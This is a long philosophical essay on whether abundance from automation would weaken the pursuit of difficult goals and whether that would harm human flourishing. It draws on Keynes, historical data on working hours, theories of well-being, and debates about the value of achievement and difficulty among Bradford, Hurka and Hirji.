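# Does abundance from automation weaken the pursuit of difficult goals, and would that matter for human flourishing?

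## What exactly is the worry?

Abundance from automation means that machines supply goods and services so cheaply that most people don't need to work to live well. No country has reached this point. Most of the argument about it is over who would own the machines and how everyone else would get a share of the wealth. A second argument is about what people would do with their time. People who can live well without trying hard may stop trying hard and fill their time with undemanding entertainment. Their lives might then go worse, even if they are comfortable. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2016), separates the two arguments and sets aside the one about distribution. This is sensible, because a society could share its wealth fairly and many of its people could still not know what to do with their time.

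### Keynes's forecast

The best-known statement of the problem is *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), which the economist John Maynard Keynes published during the Depression. Keynes predicted that within a hundred years the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high, and that a fifteen-hour week would be enough work. He distinguished absolute needs from relative ones, which people feel only because they want to stand above their neighbours and which may have no limit. Once people had met their absolute needs, he argued, they would prefer to spend their energies on something other than getting richer. The struggle for subsistence would end, and mankind would face what Keynes called its permanent problem, how to use its freedom "to live wisely and agreeably and well".

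Keynes dreaded this prospect, on rather thin evidence. He saw the idle rich as an "advance guard" for everyone else, and most of them seemed to him to have failed disastrously. His diagnosis differed somewhat from the modern one. He thought people "have been trained too long to strive and not to enjoy", mocked those who always put off enjoyment for the sake of some future purpose, and hoped for a society that honoured people who take direct pleasure in things. That sounds like an argument for striving less, but he also expected that most people would need some work to be contented, and that life would be tolerable only for those who took an active part in it rather than just looking on.

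The half of the forecast about wealth came true. Real output per person in Britain in 2011 was 5.15 times its 1931 level, according to *The 15-Hour Week*, by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2021). *Why Are We Still Working This Hard?* (Stella, 2026) puts output per person in the United States in 2024 at 7.8 times its 1930 level.

The half of Keynes's prediction about working hours did not come true. According to Crafts, British men worked about 2,500 hours a year in 1931 and 1,840 in 2011. A fifteen-hour week would be 780 hours a year. Stella found that hours worked in American business, per head of population, were 10 per cent higher in 2024 than in 1973.

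The fall in hours is larger over a longer period. Yearly hours in Germany dropped by nearly 60 per cent between the late nineteenth century and the 2010s, according to Our World in Data. In *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work*, Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues (2025) built series for the whole world from 1800 and estimated that each 1 per cent rise in hourly productivity went with a fall of about 0.15 per cent in hours. Productivity rose roughly 24-fold, so hours fell by 35 to 40 per cent (24 to the power of −0.15 is about 0.62) and output per person rose 15-fold instead of 24-fold. They call this a "political" elasticity because most of the fall came between 1860 and 1980, while trade unions and workers' parties were pressing for shorter hours.

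Much of the extra free time also came late in life. Crafts calculates that a twenty-year-old British man in 2011 could expect 58 per cent more lifetime hours outside paid work than one in 1931, with over two thirds of the gain in retirement. Some of those hours go on housework, and leisure itself rose by about 42 per cent. Crafts suggests that the need to save for a long retirement is one reason people of working age kept working.

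The century since Keynes is therefore a poor test of the worry, because people of working age never got the leisure that was supposed to harm them. The fact that they kept working also offers little reassurance. As productivity rose, people gave up more pay for each hour they took off, so they had a reason to keep working even as they grew rich. Machines that replace workers outright would remove that reason.

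The question is pressing in late 2026 because people who build AI now describe abundance as near. In *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, Knight (2026) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic on long-term income support if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, and Elon Musk on work becoming optional in under twenty years. In September, Hilotin (2026) reported in *Elon Musk* that Musk had forecast an "age of abundance" at a White House event. In *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, Teslo (2026) argues that the public fears losing purpose as well as pay, citing polls in which Americans much prefer new jobs to income support. Some of them may prefer jobs because they doubt that the support would continue.

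### The argument, premise by premise

Written out, the worry looks like this:

1. Automation removes the need for effort. Machines supply what people need whether or not those people exert themselves.
2. People who need not strive will strive less. They will attempt and finish fewer difficult things.
3. The freed time will go to passive leisure, such as watching television or scrolling, which demands little skill or exertion.
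4. Difficult striving is part of a good life, so a life with less of it is worse for the person living it.
5. Therefore abundance makes lives worse.

"Effort" here means the exertion of mental or physical resources toward a goal, however that exertion happens to feel.

The first three premises are empirical. Premise 1 is a forecast about technology and also about ownership, since even cheap goods don't free people from the need for effort if they have no income. Premise 2 is the motivational claim, and premise 3 adds a guess about where the time goes. Time diaries, experiments and the histories of people who did not have to work can all provide evidence about these claims. Premise 4 is the evaluative claim. Surveys can't settle it, although facts about how striving feels and what it leads to matter a good deal on some versions.

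Either claim can be true while the other is false. If abundance leads people to give up hard pursuits, but difficulty has no value in itself, they lose little, just as their ancestors lost little when piped water ended the walk to the well. If difficult striving is central to a good life, abundance could still be very good for it, because people released from jobs they would never have chosen might take up harder things than those jobs left them energy for. We therefore can't conclude from figures on television viewing that anybody's life has got worse, or from a sound argument for the value of mastery, a high level of skill gained through long practice, that anyone is about to abandon it.

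Even if every premise is true, it follows only that lives would get worse in one respect. Abundance would presumably also bring security and more time with friends, so whether lives would get worse overall depends on how much that one respect matters, which the premises don't establish.

The word "strive" can also mislead, because it covers both exertion and the pursuit of difficult goals. Much of the exertion that automation would remove is paid work that tires people out without building any skill they care about. A night shift in a warehouse takes plenty of effort but may involve nothing the worker would call a difficult goal. Evidence about jobs, such as falling hours of work, therefore can't simply be treated as evidence about the pursuit of difficult goals. Voluntary effort, which people choose even though nothing they need depends on it, matters most for premise 2.

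Premise 4 is also ambiguous. Striving might have final value, meaning value for its own sake, or only instrumental value, because it leads to skill, pride, company or good sleep. If its value is only instrumental, anything else that supplies those goods will do as well, and the loss of striving is a practical problem that a clever enough society could fix.

### Three degrees of abundance

How bad things could get depends on how much of the need for effort disappears, and "abundance" can mean at least three different conditions.

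The mildest case is income without work. People have enough to live on whether or not they work, but the world still needs human effort. An heir already lives like this. She doesn't need a wage, but if she trains as a nurse, her patients get care they would otherwise have gone without.

At a later stage of automation, machines outperform people at every task. This is redundancy, in which nobody needs a person's effort because a machine would do the task at least as well. The heir can still train as a nurse, but a machine would do the job better, so she would have to persist for some reason other than her patients needing her.

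The most extreme case is a world where even self-improvement takes no effort, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "solved world" in his book *Deep Utopia*. Matthew Hammerton's review of the book, also titled *Deep Utopia* (2024), describes how tiny robots would condition the body during sleep and brain editing would install knowledge and skills without study. People who wanted to become fitter or more learned would then have no reason to exercise or read for that purpose.

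Bostrom uses "shallow redundancy" for the case where machines take over people's occupations, and "deep redundancy" for the case where machines are better at nearly everything a person might do, including personal enrichment. Income without work falls outside both, since an heir can have it without any machines, but it needs separate treatment because most of the historical evidence concerns it. Aristocrats and lottery winners did not have to work, but they lived among people who did, and their efforts could still make a difference to somebody. If many of them pursued difficult goals, that may be because those goals still mattered to others, and people made redundant by machines might not do the same. If many idled, that may be because they were a small class cut off from ordinary duties. Keynes thought so, and expected whole societies to manage leisure better than the rich had. Danaher similarly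 sees good reasons to welcome the end of work, but thinks the threat to flourishing (a life going well for the person living it) grows if the technology spreads beyond the economy into the rest of life. There is no historical evidence on effortless self-improvement, only thought experiments.

### The violin and the screen

Someone with a secure income and ten free years could spend them learning the violin. That would mean daily practice, a long stretch of sounding dreadful, and a fair chance of becoming only a decent amateur. Or she could spend them on excellent films, drama and music, chosen so well for her that she is hardly ever bored. If neither choice harms her health or her friendships, which decade is better for her?

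That depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* groups theories of this into three standard families.

For hedonists, well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. On Jeremy Bentham's simple version, only the duration and intensity of the pleasure count, so entertainment as good as advertised is probably better for her than practising the violin, unless the later joy of playing makes up the difference. John Stuart Mill held that some pleasures are also higher in quality than others, but she can also get a higher pleasure from watching a fine production of *King Lear* on the sofa. A better argument for practising comes from the "paradox of hedonism", the observation that people get more pleasure when they are absorbed in something than when they aim at pleasure directly. She may enjoy the ten years more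 if she believes the music is worth the trouble, though this is a prediction about her that could turn out wrong.

The usual objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that would give a person any experiences she liked, such as that of writing a great novel, while she lay plugged in and unaware of it. Many people would refuse to plug in, and they conclude that something besides experience matters. Their refusal doesn't by itself show that playing the violin is better than watching films, because they may object to the machine's deception and not its ease, and the woman on the sofa knows she is watching a film. Somebody could refuse the machine and still see nothing wrong with ten years of good television.

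Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. If she wants to play the violin, ten years of films leave that desire unfulfilled, however pleasant they were. If she would rather watch films, the films are better for her. A crude version of the theory, which just adds up satisfied desires, implies that her life would go better if she took a drug imagined by Derek Parfit, which gives no pleasure but produces a strong craving every morning that is always easily satisfied. Few people would say that satisfying these cravings makes the addict's life go well, and compulsively checking a feed without enjoying it is similar. Desire theorists can reply by giving priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, or by asking what she would want if fully informed. The second reply matters for someone who has never been good at anything difficult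 and so has little idea what she is turning down. But full information may not change what she wants. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and still wants above all to count blades of grass. On the informed-desire view, that is the best life for her, and a life of watching television is best for a fully informed person who wants that most.

On a desire theory, whether people are worse off for striving less depends on why they strive less. If abundance leads people who still want to learn the violin to never get round to it, they are worse off. But if they stop wanting to learn it, most versions of the theory imply that they have lost nothing. On those versions, abundance could weaken the pursuit of difficult goals without making anyone's life worse.

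On the third family of theories, some things are good for people for reasons other than being pleasant or wanted. An objective list might include knowledge, friendship and perhaps achievement, meaning an outcome brought about competently through a difficult process. Perfectionists explain such lists by saying that people live well by developing and exercising their human capacities. Premise 4 fits most naturally with this family, since the violin develops her hearing, memory and coordination, and the films mostly don't. Critics call such theories élitist, because they imply that the violin could be good for a woman who hates every minute of it. Some philosophers answer with a hybrid theory, on which the goods on the list benefit a person only if she also enjoys or wants them. A hybrid theorist would recommend the violin only to someone who comes to love it.

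Perfectionism also doesn't settle whether difficulty itself has value. Suppose the same woman lives in the world where brain editing works. Overnight she goes from being unable to hold a bow to being able to play a Bach partita, and from then on she plays every day, with great skill. A perfectionist who cares about the exercise of capacities has little reason to object, and one who thinks she has missed something must explain what the ten years of scales would have added.

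## Why have thinkers feared a life without want?

Anyone who wants to defend spending ten years practicing scales can draw on two centuries of writers who thought a life with nothing to struggle for would go wrong. Some thought it would feel boring. Others thought it would lack significance, so that even if it felt pleasant, nothing in it would matter much. A third group feared that society would stop attempting great things, and cared less whether ordinary people were content. Writers often treat these fears as one, but a bored person has a problem on almost any theory of well-being, while a contented person in a society without great ambitions may have no problem at all.

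### Boredom

The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer, in *The Essays of Arthur Schopenhauer*, imagined a land of milk and honey where people got whatever they wanted at once. He predicted that they would "die of boredom or hang themselves", or else start wars. He based this on the view that pain is what we really feel, and pleasure is only the relief when a pain or a want ends. A person with no wants left has no relief to look forward to, only bare existence. Schopenhauer thought boredom is the experience of finding that bare existence is worth nothing, because if life had value in itself, just being alive would satisfy us.

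The argument's weak point is its theory of pleasure. A person who isn't hungry can enjoy the smell of a bakery, and good news can delight someone who wasn't waiting for it. Schopenhauer made an exception for purely intellectual interests, though he thought few people were capable of them. He also wrote that every satisfaction produces a new desire, so nobody's wishes ever run out, which is hard to reconcile with a paradise where people die of having none. Short of Bostrom's solved world, automation would also satisfy only some wants, since a machine can deliver a violin but its owner will still want to play it well.

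Schopenhauer's evidence was the restless rich, who hurried from place to place asking what amusements each place had. But he described them as people who had filled their purses and never put anything into their heads, so they may have lacked interests more than hardship. Even if he was right about boredom, people wouldn't necessarily turn to passive leisure, because finding ease painful gives them a motive to take up something difficult. Entertainment could remove that motive only if it relieved boredom well enough, and no entertainment in Schopenhauer's day did.

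In his *Autobiography*, John Stuart Mill describes coming to a similar fear through a breakdown. From the age of fifteen he had based his happiness on reforming the world, a goal he liked partly because he could never fully achieve it. In the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about immediately. He answered "No!", and months of depression followed. The goal no longer attracted him, so he could no longer care about working toward it.

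Mill's answer may not show that people want the pursuit rather than the prize. He was already in a dull mood in which nothing pleased him, and someone in that state would probably say no to anything. None of his great reforms had succeeded, either, so he was only imagining how success would feel. He blamed his mood mostly on an education that had trained him to analyse his feelings until they faded. His account is also guarded. Linda Austin notes in *John Stuart Mill, the Autobiography, and the Paradox of Happiness* that he cut words from his draft that had given emotional colour to his relationship with his father.

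Mill came away believing in the paradox of hedonism, and thought people should fix their minds on other people's happiness or on an art they pursue for its own sake. Abundance doesn't obviously threaten happiness of this kind. Reformers might run out of injustices, but musicians are unlikely to run out of music. (Mill did worry about this for a while. An octave has only so many notes, so he feared that composers would use up the beautiful tunes.)

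Mill also asked whether pleasures would still be pleasures if everyone were free and comfortable and "struggle and privation" no longer sustained them. He found his answer in 1828, when he first read Wordsworth's shorter poems. They gave him a joy that had nothing to do with struggle, that anybody could share, and that would grow richer as people's circumstances improved. This led him to reject the fear. His friend Roebuck, who loved action and struggle, read the same poems and preferred Byron's, so Wordsworth's may best relieve the fear in people of Mill's temperament.

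### Significance

In *Talks To Teachers On Psychology*, the psychologist and philosopher William James recalled going to Chautauqua, a lakeside settlement in New York State, for a day one summer and staying a week because it charmed him. It offered popular lectures, rowing, a chorus of seven hundred voices and unlimited soda water, and it had no poverty, crime or police. Yet as he left he caught himself saying "Ouf! what a relief!" and longing for something savage. He decided that the place had lacked danger and strenuous effort. People there were enjoying the fruits of battles already won, and our emotions seem to need the sight of a struggle still going on.

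Schopenhauer's theory doesn't explain James's objection, since James had enjoyed himself all week. He objected to what such a life amounts to, but soon came to distrust that objection. From the train to Buffalo, he saw a workman high on an iron building frame and realised he had been looking at life like a spectator who recognises heroism only in books. Firemen, miners and bridge-builders needed courage every day. For a time he went to the other extreme and, like Tolstoy, revered manual labour above everything.

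James gave that up too. Walter Wyckoff, who had chosen to work for a while as an unskilled labourer, reported that the job offered no pride or responsibility, only monotony and the wait for the signal to stop. James concluded that a significant life needs both an ideal and the effort and courage to pursue it. He thought hardship alone wasn't enough, and neither were ideals, since any idle dreamer has plenty of them.

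That formula doesn't require want. Someone with a secure income can have an ideal and work hard for it, and James granted that even at Chautauqua people probably had inner struggles he couldn't see. Abundance might still remove many occasions for courage. In "The Moral Equivalent of War", James later proposed creating such occasions on purpose.

James's standard also does not fully support premise 4. He was asking what earns a life an onlooker's admiration, and he set aside the inner joy of having ideals as a private matter. The man on the girder may be more admirable than the man in the rowing boat without being any better off. To conclude that a significant life is a flourishing one, we have to add that living admirably is good for the person who does it. Perfectionists can accept that, but hedonists will say it depends on whether the person enjoys living that way.

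### Greatness

Touring the United States in the early 1830s, the French aristocrat Alexis de Tocqueville met many people who wanted to rise but hardly any who aimed high. In *Democracy in America*, he blamed insecure comfort more than comfort itself. Old aristocratic families had always had comforts and had no fear of losing them, so they barely thought about them and turned to "more arduous and more lofty undertakings". Americans had enough comfort to develop a taste for it but too little to feel sure of it, so they spent their energy on small improvements, such as a few more strips of land or a larger house. Tocqueville thought this daily exertion narrowed their ambitions more than any lack of money did.

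If he was right, secure abundance might enlarge people's ambitions, because nobody would have to struggle for comfort. But he also noticed that people who had worked their way up to wealth kept their cautious habits and passed them on to their children, so the first generations freed from work might still have modest ambitions. He also thought aristocrats turned to spectacular debauchery when a strong king or a weak people shut them out of public affairs. Their position was something like that of people under redundancy, because they had every comfort but nothing important left to do.

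These claims rest on Tocqueville's impressions of whole social classes, and he probably described his own class generously. The United States, which he found short of lofty ambition, later put people on the Moon. To counter small desires, he proposed exposing society to difficulty and danger from time to time.

Tocqueville also feared a mild, fatherly government that would secure people's pleasures and manage their affairs until the only thing left was to spare them "all the trouble of living". He argued that people who never decide small things gradually lose the power to decide anything. This is an argument against dependence, so it would apply to a society whose machines or officials chose on people's behalf, but not to one that was merely rich.

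In Nietzsche's *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, the prophet Zarathustra warns a crowd about the "last human being", often translated as "the last man", who works only for entertainment and never lets it become a strain. The last human beings look after their health, enjoy small pleasures by day and by night, and long for nothing greater. "We invented happiness," they say, and blink. The crowd interrupts to beg Zarathustra to turn them into people like that.

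The crowd has a point, because the last human beings are healthy and content and have what they want. Hedonists and most desire theorists would have to say that their lives go well. Nietzsche's Zarathustra objects that humanity ought to be a bridge to something higher, but that is a claim about the species, not the welfare of its members. A society could stop producing Beethovens while life got better for everyone in it. Perfectionists can reply that the last human beings are worse off because they waste their capacities, but they need their own argument for this, since Zarathustra's speech is mostly contempt.

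Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) added rulers who manufacture the contentment. Its epigraph is from the philosopher Nicolas Berdyaev, who warned that utopias had become achievable and the problem now was how to avoid them. Huxley's rulers condition people from before birth to love their assigned lives, and give them a drug, soma, for any remaining sadness. Readers may recoil from the manipulation more than from the comfort, just as people may refuse Nozick's machine because it deceives them.

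Huxley's citizens aren't idle, either. One of the rulers, Mustapha Mond, explains that the government could easily cut the lower castes' working day to three or four hours. It once tried this in Ireland, he says, and the only results were unrest and a large rise in soma use.

### The case for leisure

In the same year, Bertrand Russell (1932) recommended a four-hour working day in *In Praise of Idleness* and expected the reverse. He thought city people watched films and football because work had used up their energy. With energy to spare, they would go back to pleasures in which they took part, as peasants had once danced. He guessed that at least one person in a hundred would use the time for something of public importance. He admitted that people used to long hours would be bored if their work suddenly ended, so he wanted schools to teach tastes that would make leisure rewarding. The economist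 Tibor Scitovsky later stressed the same need in his work on comfort.

Russell was reviving an old idea. Aristotle held in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that we work in order to have leisure, as we make war in order to have peace. In the *Politics* he reserves the word leisure for activities worth doing for their own sake, such as philosophy and music, rather than for rest. He treats amusement as a medicine for tired workers. Like Nietzsche, he would have disapproved of years of idleness, but he believed that people could learn to live actively without need to drive them. He blamed Sparta's decline on an education that prepared its citizens for war but didn't teach them how to live in peace.

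The old leisure class complicates Russell's argument. He credited it with nearly everything we call civilisation, but added that for each Darwin it also produced tens of thousands of country gentlemen whose thinking never went beyond hunting foxes and punishing poachers. Those gentlemen weren't worn out by work, so exhaustion can't explain why so few of them did anything serious. But fox-hunting takes skill and nerve, so they do fit Russell's prediction that rested people choose active pleasures, even if he disliked the ones they chose. He also wanted to keep four hours of work a day, which he thought just enough to make leisure delightful, so his essay doesn't defend a life without necessary work.

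### Who praises struggle?

Russell suspected that people who insist on hard work usually want others to do it. He wrote that the rich had preached the dignity of labour for thousands of years while avoiding it themselves, and he remembered an old duchess asking what the poor wanted with holidays.

The charge fits some of these writers better than others. Schopenhauer lived on an inheritance and Tocqueville had a château. James joked that, as a professor on full salary, he had a duty to explain his reaction to Chautauqua. But Mill went to work for the East India Company at seventeen, and Nietzsche wrote through years of severe illness. The advocates of leisure weren't labourers either. Russell was an earl, and Aristotle assumed that slaves would do the work, although he remarked that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves.

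Rich thinkers can be right about hardship, but their testimony is limited because most of them knew best the struggles they had chosen or could walk away from. They are better witnesses to voluntary effort than to forced toil. Even Wyckoff could leave, and James found Wyckoff's labour heroic because Wyckoff had taken it on for a purpose. By Wyckoff's account, the rest of the gang had to work or starve, and they did as little as they could. The praise of struggle gives no reason to preserve jobs like theirs.

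### What the fears predict

If Schopenhauer was right, people freed from need should become more bored and stay that way, and those with few intellectual interests should suffer most. It would count against him if people were restless for a few months and then found a new occupation. Mill's answer implies that comfort should not dull people's enjoyment of landscape or poetry.

Tocqueville's explanation implies that people who are sure of their income will attempt harder things than people who live equally well but could lose what they have, and that this difference will shrink if nothing the first group does can matter to anyone else.

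Russell and Huxley's character Mond make opposite forecasts about shorter working hours. Russell expects passive leisure to fall once people have had time to recover from work, while Mond expects people to look for new ways to escape their free time. A fair test would have to last longer than a holiday. It should also compare people who learned demanding pastimes when young with people who never did, since Russell thought people needed education to use leisure well.

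Claims about significance and greatness are harder to check. Researchers can ask people whether their lives feel meaningful, but James was asking whether those lives deserve admiration. Historians can count ambitious projects, but the count doesn't show whether anyone is worse off without them. Suppose a woman stops working, fills her days with small pleasures, attempts nothing difficult and stays cheerful for thirty years. Her life would be evidence against Schopenhauer and would match what Nietzsche expected, but whether anything had gone wrong in it would still be an open question.

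## Is difficulty good in itself, or only for what it brings?

A woman who stays cheerful for thirty years without attempting anything difficult has missed out on achievement. Whether she is worse off depends on what makes achievement good. The obvious answer is its results. Curing a disease is good because people get well, and on this view a hard-won cure is no better than an easy one. If achievement were good only for its results, premise 4 would be false, and we would have nothing to regret if machines got better results without any struggle.

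The philosopher Gwen Bradford, in *Failure*, calls this the "Simple Product" view and thinks ordinary examples refute it. A marathon ends at a finish line and a climb ends on top of a mountain. Neither is an especially valuable place to be, yet most people count both as achievements. Anyone who agrees has to find some value in the process. Bradford and the philosopher Thomas Hurka both try to locate that value, and they place it in different parts of the process.

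### Goals within goals

Hurka's theory, in his half of *Games and the Good* (Hurka and Tasioulas), starts from a comparison with knowledge. Understanding a law that explains many facts is better than knowing how many grains of sand are on seven beaches. Hurka thinks facts gain value when they explain other facts, and goals similarly gain value when a person reaches them by means of other goals.

He proposes a deliberately artificial scoring system. Each goal a person achieves, other than by luck, earns one unit, plus one more for every other goal she achieved as a means to it. Suppose a violinist wants to perform a partita. She must first master its fast passages and its chords, each of which requires getting two exercises right. The four exercises earn 1 unit each, the two techniques earn 3 each, and the performance earns 7, for a total of 17. Someone who finishes seven unrelated errands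 also achieves seven goals, but earns only 7 units.

Depth matters as well as number. If six exercises led straight to the performance, with no techniques in between, the total would be 6 + 7 = 13. But a single chain of seven steps, each a means to the next, would score 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 = 28. Oddly, then, filling in seven forms, each required to apply for the next, would score higher than the partita. Hurka's refinements help with this. He would give extra credit for variety and precision, and for goals that extend over more time or more objects, and he might give little credit to sub-goals that are all of one repetitive type.

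On this theory, complexity makes many difficult activities good. It also makes them difficult, because a complex plan can go wrong in more places and takes more skill to manage. Success matters too, so if the violinist practises well and then botches the performance, she loses its 7 units and keeps the other 10. The theory explains the value of brute strength less well. Hurka admits he isn't sure why we value the physical side of weightlifting and boxing but not of pie-eating contests.

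He also thinks it is a further good to love a good thing for the feature that makes it good. So a climber who takes the hard route because it is hard gains both from the difficulty and from caring about it.

### Effort and the will

Bradford holds that the value lies in effort. In her book *Achievement* (2015), summarised in *Featured Philosop-her* (Bradford 2016), she defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently causes a product. Competence means, roughly, knowing what you are doing, so a golfer who swings while facing the wrong way has not achieved a hole-in-one if a passing bird drops the ball in.

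Bradford holds that how difficult something is depends on how much intense effort it takes from the person doing it. Tying shoelaces is an achievement for someone with one arm, but not for most adults. She rejects complexity as the test. Von Kriegstein (2016) reports her argument in *Review of Gwen Bradford*: talking in your native language is complex but easy, while holding a heavy rock over your head is simple but hard. Only effort above a certain intensity counts, because otherwise a long enough stretch of very light work would be more difficult than an hour of very hard work.

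People mostly avoid difficulty, so it seems strange to call it good. Bradford gives a perfectionist explanation. Perfectionists usually say that exercising reason is good for us, and she says the same of the will. Difficult activity exercises the will, and competence exercises reason. An achievement combines the two in one process, which she thinks is worth more than exercising each separately.

Bradford counts a wide range of activities as achievements, including subsistence farming, raising children at home and even doing laundry with a washboard. Some exhausting paid work would presumably qualify too, so on her view automation could remove many achievements that nobody had thought of as difficult goals.

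Bradford's best-known argument compares two novelists, Smith and Jones, who write equally good books. Smith has the usual ups and downs. Jones loses his house, his dog, his wife and months of work, and suffers from depression throughout. She thinks Jones's achievement is clearly greater, and since the books are equally good, the extra difficulty must explain it.

Many people will share her reaction, but it may be a reaction to Jones himself rather than to how well his life is going. We can admire him without thinking the fire benefited him in any way. The same difference between admiring someone and thinking he is better off appeared in James's thoughts about the workman on the girder.

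### A helicopter, two pianists and a washboard

Both theories sensibly imply that a passenger who reaches the top of Everest by helicopter has achieved little or nothing, because she exerts no effort and achieves hardly any sub-goals, though she enjoys the same view as a climber. The same is not true of her pilot. Bradford notes that flying a helicopter to the summit is so hard that she knew of only one person who had done it.

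Hurka's and Bradford's theories disagree about talent. Suppose two pianists play a sonata equally well, but the gifted one finds it easy and the ungifted one has to work hard at every bar. Hurka's theory rates their achievements about equally, since they reach much the same goals by much the same means. Bradford's theory implies that the ungifted pianist achieves more, and that the performance isn't an achievement for the gifted one if she plays without any effort.

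Bradford accepts that if the violinist Jascha Heifetz played a Paganini caprice effortlessly, it would not be an achievement for him. She adds that the performance would still be an achievement in a looser sense, because most talented violinists would find it difficult. Von Kriegstein (2019), in *On Being Difficult*, replies that none of those other violinists was playing, so if the performance wasn't an achievement for Heifetz, it wasn't an achievement for anyone.

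She could point instead to the years of practice that made the caprice easy. But von Kriegstein argues that some mediocre footballer has surely trained as hard as Lionel Messi, and Messi still achieves more on the pitch. Von Kriegstein concludes that there must be a second kind of difficulty besides effort, which depends on how likely people in general would be to fail.

*Effort and Achievement* (von Kriegstein, 2017) gives Bradford's verdict some support by separating two meanings of "effort". Effort can mean the amount of mental and physical resources a person spends, or the share of her resources that she spends. Donations differ in the same way, since a billionaire who gives 31 million dollars to a campaign may be giving 1 per cent of what he has, while somebody else who gives 2,500 dollars parts with half. A child who swims a kilometre may use no more energy than an Olympic champion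 would, but she gets much closer to her limit. Von Kriegstein thinks the share mostly explains why the swim is the greater achievement for her, and the same could be true of the ungifted pianist.

Bradford grants that washing clothes in a basin is an achievement, even though it makes the task needlessly hard. She thinks we still shouldn't do it, partly because we have more reason to pursue better achievements. She also thinks hobbies support her view of difficulty. People bake bread and brew beer when they could easily buy better, and they do so in their leisure time, when they choose activities for their own sake. This is suggestive, but the bakers may enjoy kneading dough rather than the difficulty of baking.

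Athletes are more selective about difficulty than Bradford's theory implies. Hassan (2015), in *Gwen Bradford, Achievement*, observes that weightlifters add weight to the bar but don't numb their fingers, though either would make the lift harder. A ruined court and bad racquets also make a tennis match harder, but not obviously better. Von Kriegstein adds that effort contributes nothing if the person believes it doesn't improve her chances of success. Effort spent on a clumsy method counts if she thinks she needs that method, but effort spent on a plan she no longer expects to work does not.

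This last rule applies to abundance. Someone who scrubs shirts only to get them clean, knowing a machine would do it better, is wasting her effort. If her goal is to learn to wash by hand, the same effort isn't wasted. People who know that machines could get all the results they want would therefore need goals that include doing the thing themselves. Such goals resemble games, which the philosopher Bernard Suits defines as voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles.

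Evil projects are a problem for both theories. A genocide can be complex and take enormous effort, but few people want to say that this makes it even slightly better. For those persuaded by this objection, Hurka offers the weaker claim that difficulty adds value only when the aim is good or neutral. Bradford thinks such a rule would be too strict because it would deny value to the difficulty of elaborate practical jokes. In her view, the process is still valuable, but the evil result is bad, and so is its combination with the process. In a review, von Kriegstein objects that she must still allow for an evil achievement so impressive that it is good overall. Evil projects are less of a problem for Premise 4, which concerns only the person striving. A burglar might be better off in one respect for having planned a brilliant heist, even though the world is worse for it.

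### Which difficulties are worth keeping?

The philosopher Sukaina Hirji makes the most damaging objection to Bradford in *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2018). Hirji borrows two characters from Virginia Woolf, a brother and sister in Elizabethan England who are equally gifted at poetry. William goes to school and then to London, and writes masterpieces. Judith does housework, marries against her will, puts up with ridicule, and writes middling sonnets on scraps of paper.

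If effort determines the value of an achievement, Judith achieves at least as much as William, and more than she would have achieved if she had been free to write better poems. Hirji finds this hard to believe, especially from a perfectionist, who is supposed to care whether people develop their abilities. Bradford can answer that we admire William's poems for what they give to readers, and that we underrate Judith's determination. But Hirji asks us to suppose that they exert the same effort. William spends his on revising his lines, while Judith spends much of hers on getting to write at all. She has shown great strength of will, but she has still lost the chance to write better poems.

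Hirji therefore separates difficulties that belong to an activity from difficulties that get in its way, a distinction Hassan had also pressed. In her own theory an achievement still has to be competent, but in place of being difficult it must test the limit of one of the person's capacities, such as creativity, physical ability, reason or perhaps the will. That often takes effort. But when a violinist plays a fiendish piece with ease after months of practice, Hirji thinks the ease is part of the achievement, because it shows how far she has developed her skill. If she hurt her wrist before the concert she would have achieved less, though she would have done all the same training. (Von Kriegstein's 2017 paper takes the other side and says that when we admire ease, we are admiring ability.)

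Hirji's view is vaguer than Bradford's. She leaves the exact list of capacities open, and her view sometimes gives no overall winner. For example, if Jones's troubles had made his novel worse than Smith's, he would have shown more force of will than Smith but less creativity. But her view explains the cases of the poets, the tennis court and the weightlifter's fingers, which Bradford's theory can't easily explain.

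Machines could take away the kind of difficulty that held Judith back, such as housework, money worries and a shortage of free time, but a sonnet would be as hard to write as ever. If Hirji is right, abundance could greatly increase the amount of achievement in the world, provided that people in Judith's position then wrote.

The worth of the result may also matter, though less than the Simple Product view claims. Hirji thinks a gift for poetry is a gift for making good poems, so Judith can't fully use hers while she writes middling ones. Hurka argues that doing something difficult is better in itself if it also brings about something good, so he thinks Nelson Mandela deserves more admiration than the chess champion Garry Kasparov, however hard chess is.

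Hurka applies this to a world where food and cures come at the push of a button. People there could farm or practise medicine as a pastime, with all the old complexity, but they would miss the extra value of actually feeding or curing anyone. He still thinks such a world could be better overall than ours. But the loss of that value is real, and it wouldn't show up as a decline in striving, because even the most energetic people would experience it.

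### The hedonist's explanation

Hedonists can accept most of these judgments about achievement and still deny that difficulty has any final value. People feel good after doing hard things. Von Kriegstein remarks that even food tastes better after a day of successful hard work. Effort also tends to produce skill, useful results and other people's respect. Children who grow up hearing effort praised, usually for good practical reasons, could easily come to feel that it is good in itself, as a miser comes to love money. On this account, our intuitions about the summit and the novel are habits formed in a world where effort usually brought benefits, and they may be unreliable in a world where it doesn't.

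The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that difficulty is good only for what it brings. People could have learned to value friendship in a similar way, and friendship might still be good in itself. Von Kriegstein also notes that we admire persistence in the pursuit of trivial goals, such as a personal best in an amateur sport, though a hedonist can attribute that to the same habit. Bradford objects that many worthwhile achievements may bring more pain than pleasure. A hedonist will reply that those weren't worth it for the achiever, unless they helped somebody else. Her stronger objection is that hedonism can't distinguish achieving something from merely having the experience of achieving it.

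### Does doing matter beyond feeling?

Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experiences she chose, supports that objection. According to Ben Bramble's survey *Experience Machine* (2016), Nozick concluded that if hedonism were true, plugging in would be the best life or tie for the best. Hurka uses the case to support his own theory. People in the machine wrongly believe they are climbing Everest, so they lack both knowledge and achievement, which he regards as two forms of rational connection to reality.

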